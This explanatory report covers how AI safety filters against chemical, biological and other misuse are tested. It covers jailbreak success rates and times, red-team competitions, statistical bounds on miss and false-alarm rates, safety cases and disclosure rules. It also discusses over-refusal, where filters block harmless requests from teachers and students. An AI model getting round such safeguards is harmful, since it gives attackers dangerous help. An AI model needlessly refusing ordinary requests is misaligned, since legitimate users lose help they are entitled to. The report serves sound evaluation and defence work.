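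The times varied just as much within a single model, which took about five hours to break for requests about biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in particular areas, including separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. If so, a filter's record on biological weapons is weak evidence of how well the same company's safeguards handle fraud.

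The hours an attack takes depend on who is attacking. The 10-minute attack used a public method that the team already knew, so the figure leaves out the work of inventing it. A long search can also produce a method that others reuse in minutes. Hours also can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's dollar figure. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, a seven-hour attack costs $700 in labor, far less than $14,200, but FAR.AI's figure covers only queries and assumes that the attacker already has its toolkit.

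### Newer results from public competitions

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, has more recent figures on the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. It covers both one-message and longer attacks.

| System | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

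An attack that works on 3% of requests counts in Gray Swan's figures but would fall far short of FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak. The figures therefore don't mean that OpenAI's safeguards have weakened since July, when Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people adapt their attacks to the replies they get. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to more than 20 anonymous models and broke safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

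Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded, with a mean of 133 breaks each. The 2.8% average therefore doesn't describe the typical participant or the skilled ones. Some people probably found a method that worked and reused it. An operator worried about a few capable attackers would learn more from how quickly the best participants broke each model than from the average.

### The cost to everyone else

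None of the attack results so far includes a false alarm rate. A system that refused every request would rank first on FAR.AI's leaderboard and have a resilience gap of zero. Claude Fable 5's early filter blocked every plain harmful request, but an accurate filter could do that, and so could one that blocks nearly everything on those topics.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on December 1 that combines five evaluations into one score. One is an adapted version of OR-Bench, the set of harmless but alarming prompts described earlier, and another tests whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

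A combined score prevents a system from getting the top score by refusing everything, but it can hide differences in behavior. Suppose a weighted average counts the refusal rate on harmful requests twice as much as the answer rate on harmless ones. A system that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores (2 × 99 + 60)/3, or 86. A system that manages 86% on both gets the same score. The first system would frustrate legitimate users, such as chemistry teachers, by refusing 40% of harmless requests, while the second lets through 14 times as many harmful ones.

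Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is reasonable, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But a low score for an open-weight model isn't evidence that filters fail, because the test didn't include one. The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it omits many of the borderline cases in which a filter is most likely to confuse a request's topic with the user's intention.

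SecureBio measures such cases in biology with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by experts. The prompts cover the most dangerous topics, research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and questions that are harmless or close to the boundary. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers. Between early October and early November, most results stayed flat, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

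This happened after the model had been released. A company can adjust a filter or its threshold without announcing a new model, so a test result describes the system as it was on the date of the test. A change of that size could also alter the results of attack tests.

### Why the tests seem to disagree

GAO got an attack plan from all four platforms in the spring, and in July Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for models from two of the same four companies. Different model versions may explain part of the difference in results, but the tests also measured different things.

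| Test | Attacker | What counts as success | Includes harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Static combinations of known techniques | Harmful answers to 75% of a domain's requests | No |
| Maple and colleagues | Static, single-message attacks | One unsafe response | No |
| Artificial Analysis | Common techniques | Combined score | Yes |
| GAO | Investigators who worked around refusals | One feasible plan | No |
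| Davies | Expert team searching for new attacks | A universal jailbreak | No |
| Gray Swan (competition) | Participants who adapt their attacks | One break | No |

GAO's investigators needed to obtain only one plan and could change their approach after each refusal, while FAR.AI's attacks had to work unchanged on most of 72 requests. A system could easily fail GAO's test and pass FAR.AI's, and a company that cited only the FAR.AI result would describe its safeguards accurately but incompletely.

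The tests also differ in how they handle equivalence. Most judge the reply without checking whether the rewritten request still means the same as the original. Among the automatic tests, the one by Timm and colleagues checks this most thoroughly. Two experts reviewed each request in the more technical half of the set, partly to check that nobody could make it harmless by rephrasing it. The graders also check relevance, and human labelers rejected replies when the attack had oversimplified the request. These steps guard against counting harmless rewrites as misses, but the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

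## What evaluation would justify confidence in a deployed filter?

Developers have no agreed way to judge whether a filter is good enough to deploy. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a report by the policy institute GovAI, starts from this problem. Published guidance and the evidence so far still suggest a sensible order for evaluating a filter. The table lists nine steps, what passing each one supports, and what it leaves open.

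| Step | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what the filter should block | Testers can agree on which verdicts are errors | How often the filter makes them |
| 2. Keep some concepts and styles of rewriting out of training | The filter copes with new ideas and wordings like those held back | Styles that nobody thought of |
| 3. Check that rewrites keep their meaning | The miss rate counts real misses | How easily an attacker could find one |
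| 4. Run known attacks, alone and combined | Copying a public attack probably won't work | Attacks adjusted to this filter |
| 5. Hire skilled people to adapt attacks to the filter | Beating it usually takes more than the stated access and budget | Better or richer attackers |
| 6. Measure false alarms at the deployed threshold | Legitimate users can work with the filter | Its miss rate |
| 7. Judge the whole system's output | Attackers rarely get harmful help | Which safeguard stopped them |
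| 8. Prove narrow properties | No input in a stated set changes the verdict | Inputs outside the set, and whether the verdict is right |
| 9. Test again after every change | The results apply to the current version | New attacks between tests |

### Deciding what counts as an error

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) also begins with written requirements. For example, if a usage policy forbids using the model for cyberattacks, the Institute advises developers to require that the safeguards prevent such use, and to specify which attackers they have in mind. The travel company from earlier would have to decide whether "What is your refund policy?" counts as a refund dispute, and whether the filter has to stop a determined customer or only a casual one.

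BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 542 biology prompts, shows how detailed a specification may need to be. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) assigns 249 prompts to the most dangerous topics, 149 to research that only verified scientists should be able to discuss, and 144 to questions that models should always answer. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to reach consensus after three rounds of review.

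Whether a filter should block the 149 research prompts depends on who is asking, so a miss rate for them can't be interpreted unless the developer says which users the filter served. GovAI therefore wants developers to report results for each major way they offer a model, rather than once per model.

Developers should also choose their pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise people argue about the standard and the result at the same time. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how government officials "improvised" when they feared that users could get around the safeguards on Claude Fable, which Anthropic had released to the public.

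### What a clean result proves

Suppose a filter misses a share $p$ of some kind of harmful input. The chance that it catches $n$ independently drawn inputs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a miss, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A clean result there gives a bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. That rules out common failures but not rare ones, since a system that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tests without a miss, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

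The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If all 1,000 were plain English paraphrases, it doesn't cover requests framed as stories or written in Amharic. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar prompt set with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries. The test prompts therefore don't resemble ordinary traffic, but their designers never intended them to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against.

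Rewrites of the same request also tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than independent tests. If each request has $m$ rewrites and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, a standard correction gives the effective number of tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If a tester writes 25 versions of each of 40 requests and the correlation is 0.1, the 1,000 rewrites are equivalent to about 294 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. If all 25 versions of a request always got the same verdict, the tester would have only 40 independent tests and a bound of 7.2%. Kaur warns that using $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the formula for the bound is only an approximation, and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

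Developers therefore need to say whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which found harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts but sampled five responses per prompt. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful (0.24% to 1.2%).

### The worst kind of rewrite

An average over all rewrites can conceal a failure that an attacker would find quickly. Here is a made-up test of 1,000 harmful rewrites.

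| Kind of rewrite | Tests | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Typos | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Translation | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Story | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The developer could truthfully report a miss rate of 5%. But an attacker who tries one rewrite of each kind should get at least 60% of requests through, because the filter misses that share of stories. If the tester had used only ten stories, the filter would have missed about six of them, and the average miss rate would have been about 2.7%. A report should therefore give every row and highlight the worst.

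Each row needs enough tests of its own. If the filter missed none of 50 stories, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for stories would still be 5.8%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 tests per row with no misses, or about 440 per row to be 95% sure that all four bounds hold at once.

The table covers only the styles the tester thought of, such as stories. Holding back entire styles from training tests whether the filter works on styles it hasn't seen. A random split of the rewrites wouldn't test this, because it would put stories in both the training data and the test. The same applies to concepts, and the hardest test combines a held-back concept with a held-back style.

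The number of styles matters more here than the number of rewrites. Suppose a developer holds back three styles, writes 1,000 rewrites in each, and finds that the filter meets its pass mark on all three. With $n = 3$, the formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of styles that the filter would fail. Even this bound assumes that attackers choose styles the way the developer did. Another 1,000 rewrites in one of the three styles would make the result for that style more precise but would not show how the filter performs on a fourth.

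All these counts assume that the rewrites are still harmful. Human reviewers should check every rewrite that the filter allowed and a random sample of those it blocked. They should judge each one against the written specification, without seeing the filter's verdict. If they use a judge model for the rest, they should report its error rates on each kind of rewrite.

### Attackers with a stated budget

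Known attacks are a sensible next test because they are easy to run on every version of the filter. The tester should combine them, as Timm and colleagues did, and apply the same attacks to harmless requests as a control.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and the training program MATS wrote the most detailed public plan for testing safeguards against adaptive attacks. Their paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), describes how a hypothetical developer would run the test. Each tester gets a set of harmful requests and may reword them, split them up or work on them in any order. The developer records how many requests the tester has fulfilled after each hour of work, which produces a curve rather than a pass or fail result.

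To motivate testers, the plan pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and pays members of the public only if they succeed. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, because a successful attack could delay a launch and lower the share price. Testers get at least the access and resources that attackers would have, including a budget for buying jailbreaks on the black market.

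Account bans would waste the testers' time, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to the tester's total. A separate team measures that replacement time. For example, if a tester works for 30 hours, would have been banned four times and would need five hours to replace each account, the developer records 50 hours.

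Kaur points out that such a campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the tester sends, because each message depends on earlier replies. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next one's chance of success is still 26%.

Failed campaigns can nevertheless be strong evidence if the testers are good enough. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign breaks a weak filter and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks a strong one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the filter is strong by

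$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}.$$

In Kaur's illustration, if testers break weak filters 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, a single failure to break a filter multiplies the odds that it is strong by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If they break weak filters 90% of the time and strong ones 85% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If they break 5% of filters of either kind, a failure doesn't change the odds.

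To estimate $q_1$, the developer can have the same testers attack a filter with a known weakness. Kaur says that developers routinely build such comparison systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that success rate, a reader can't tell whether testers failed to break the deployed filter because it is strong or because they lack skill.

### False alarms at the threshold in use

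Developers often don't report the false alarm rate that users will experience. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defenses against malicious documents planted in the sources a chatbot searches. For 12 of these defenses, the developers hadn't published a false alarm rate at the deployed threshold. A high AUC is not a substitute, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds.

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks will be harmless, even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. The table gives rounded figures for a million requests.

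| Request | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 5,090 blocked requests, or 1.8%, are harmful. The filter is still useful, since a blocked request is about 177 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. But an operator who treated each block as proof of bad intent would make about 55 false accusations for every correct one.

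A second check on blocked requests can reduce false blocks. If it confirms 90% of the harmful requests and only 1% of the harmless ones, 81 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones stay blocked, so 62% of the remaining blocks are correct. However, it also lets through nine harmful requests that the first filter had blocked. The 1% must be measured on harmless requests that the first filter blocked, because these are harder to clear than ordinary traffic.

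Misses are also hard to measure in live traffic because only about one in 100,000 allowed requests is harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 allowed requests at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one, so the developer has to rely on constructed tests.

An overall false alarm rate can also conceal a group of users whose harmless requests are often blocked. Suppose 1% of traffic comes from biology students. A filter that blocks 40% of their harmless requests and 0.1% of everyone else's has an overall rate of 0.5%, the same as in the example above. Developers therefore need to measure the false alarm rate separately on hard harmless cases, using enough of them to get a precise estimate. Even zero false alarms on BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts would be consistent with a true rate of 2.1% on prompts of that kind.

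### From blocked requests to prevented harm

Tests of the filter alone show where it fails, but a decision about deployment also depends on what an attacker gains. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the answer of a model without safeguards). They then estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. If some amount of progress takes time $t$ with an unguarded assistant, and getting past the safeguards adds time $E$, then

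$$p_{\text{guarded}}(t + E) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(t),$$

where each $p$ is the attacker's chance of causing harm after that much time.

In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack. Half give up after 30 days and half after 90. The safeguards triple the time needed to make any given progress, so 90 days of work achieves what 30 days would without them.

| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | After 90 days | Expected successes per year |
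|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.055 |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 5% | 0.300 |
| Guarded assistant | 0.2% | 1% | 0.060 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.245 successes a year, and the guarded one adds 0.005. An imperfect filter can therefore prevent nearly all of the added harm if most attackers give up. This conclusion depends on guesses about how many attackers there are and when they give up, and Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model also applies better to harms that require a long project than to harms that require only a few answers.

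This stage should include certificates for properties that can be stated exactly, such as erase-and-check's guarantee for text added to a request. The report should name the permitted changes next to the result, as in "certified against 20 added tokens", because readers may assume that "certified robust" also covers rewording.

### When to test again

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents, calls for recertification after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule. That is a good default for filters, though not every change requires repeating every test.

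If a filter blocks inputs that score above a threshold, lowering the threshold can't create new misses, so the developer only has to measure false alarms again. After raising it, the developer has to repeat the attacks. If the filter is a separate guard model, replacing the chatbot doesn't change the filter's verdicts on users' prompts. But the new chatbot may understand disguised requests that the old one couldn't decode, so the developer needs to test the whole system again. If the filter is a probe on the chatbot's activations, replacing the chatbot requires the full set of tests, because the new model produces different activations.

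A filter can also become less safe as new attacks appear, even if it doesn't change. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Earlier test results don't show how well a filter would withstand it. To account for new attacks, the developer described by Clymer and colleagues keeps testing after release, looks for attacks online as a real attacker would, and fixes or restricts the system within a month if the estimated risk approaches its limit. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak takes about three months to push the risk over the limit, so responding within a month is fast enough, but it would be too slow if an attack took only a few days to do the same.

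Companies' own schedules can be slower. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider updating the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

Monitoring can provide some coverage between tests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes running a second classifier beside the filter and raising an alarm when the two keep disagreeing. This may reveal an attack designed for the filter alone, but an attacker who optimizes against both could avoid detection.

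### Turning results into a decision

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its four parts: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which they hold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that aerospace, nuclear and car companies used safety cases first.

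A safety case for a filter is useful because it requires the developer to write down every assumption. In Clymer and colleagues' case, the developer must argue that the test requests resemble what attackers would ask, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the testers are more skilled than the attackers. It must also argue that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that staff will fix problems in time. If a developer is 90% sure of each of these five claims and they are independent, it should be 59% sure that all five are true. Clymer and colleagues compensate by choosing cautious assumptions, so that one mistake doesn't necessarily overturn the conclusion.

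GovAI's seven recommendations concentrate on what developers publish:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, with a breakdown by type of biological risk and false alarm rates on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Report on each major deployment separately.
4. State how the safeguards will get stronger as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse.
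5. Report how new findings lead to a reassessment.
6. Give vetted researchers access to more capable models.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access relaxes the restrictions.

The UK Institute's guidance has five steps: state the requirements, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. Like GovAI, the Institute considers a single test before release insufficient. But its guidance lets developers choose among red-teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks, whereas GovAI wants shared benchmarks so that readers can compare companies. An argument tailored to one system can address its risks better, but may be impossible to compare with an argument for another system. Developers could reasonably do both, by running a small common test and writing a longer argument for their own system.

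The guidance also differs on independent testers. The UK Institute wants third parties either to gather evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Clymer and colleagues let the developer hire the testers but try to remove the testers' incentives to be lenient. GovAI's summary of its recommendations doesn't mention independent testers, while Kaur argues that only independent evaluation can deal with a developer's conflict of interest. However, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both outside testers' independence and the science they rely on.

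Testers' access may matter as much as their independence. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UK Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could use versions of the models that don't refuse requests and could read the safety monitor's reasoning.

### Can developers afford this?

The full protocol would be excessive for a travel company's refund filter. A written policy, a few hundred checked rewrites and a measured false alarm rate would probably be enough, because a mistake does little harm.

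Kaur shows how the stakes can determine the size of a test. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and thinks a system is equally likely to have a high or a low failure rate. To justify release, a result with no failures must be at least 100 times as likely at the low rate as at the high rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, this takes 915 tests. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000. For even rarer failures, money is soon better spent on skilled testers or other safeguards than on more fixed prompts.

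### Keeping attacks secret

Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, so developers have a good reason to keep some results private. The UK Institute's answer is to show the full argument to relevant third parties and publish a redacted version. Without publishing any prompts, a developer can reveal how many people attacked the filter, what they knew, how long they worked and how often each broad kind of attack succeeded.

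In practice, developers often withhold much more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programs for biological and chemical jailbreaks bar participants from disclosing their findings without permission. Anthropic's restriction applies even after the jailbreak is fixed. The developers also grade severity themselves, using criteria that outsiders can't see. Readers therefore can't tell whether nobody has found a universal jailbreak or whether someone has but isn't allowed to say so. Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks is more open, since anyone can submit findings without a confidentiality agreement and publish them after agreeing on the timing.

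Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover full prompts and harmful answers but allow a general description once the developer has fixed the problem. They also propose an independent body to grade reports, notify every affected company and publish statistics. These changes would make a claim of "no known jailbreak" much easier to check. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the subject well but also has a professional interest in outside testing.

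### Weak testers and leaked tests

No testing protocol can rule out the possibility that real attackers are better than the testers. Clymer and colleagues limit their claim to novices with less than $30,000, so a pass wouldn't justify confidence against a skilled and well-funded group. Even novices may succeed where testers failed if there are many more of them. If each person has an independent 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a team of 20 testers has an 18% chance of finding one, but 2,000 users almost certainly will. Giving testers extra access and information can partly compensate for their smaller numbers, and a continuing reward program brings in more people.

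Developers can also improve a score by training on the test. Clymer and colleagues forbid training on the testers' prompts except through the process that repairs vulnerabilities during deployment. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access. A test can also become less informative without a leak. OpenAI was right to fix the weakness that SecureBio's benchmark exposed in GPT-6.2 Astra, but a perfect score on the same benchmark after the fix is weaker evidence about other wordings. A developer that repairs a filter after a failed test needs new rewrites for the next test, preferably from people who didn't write the first set.
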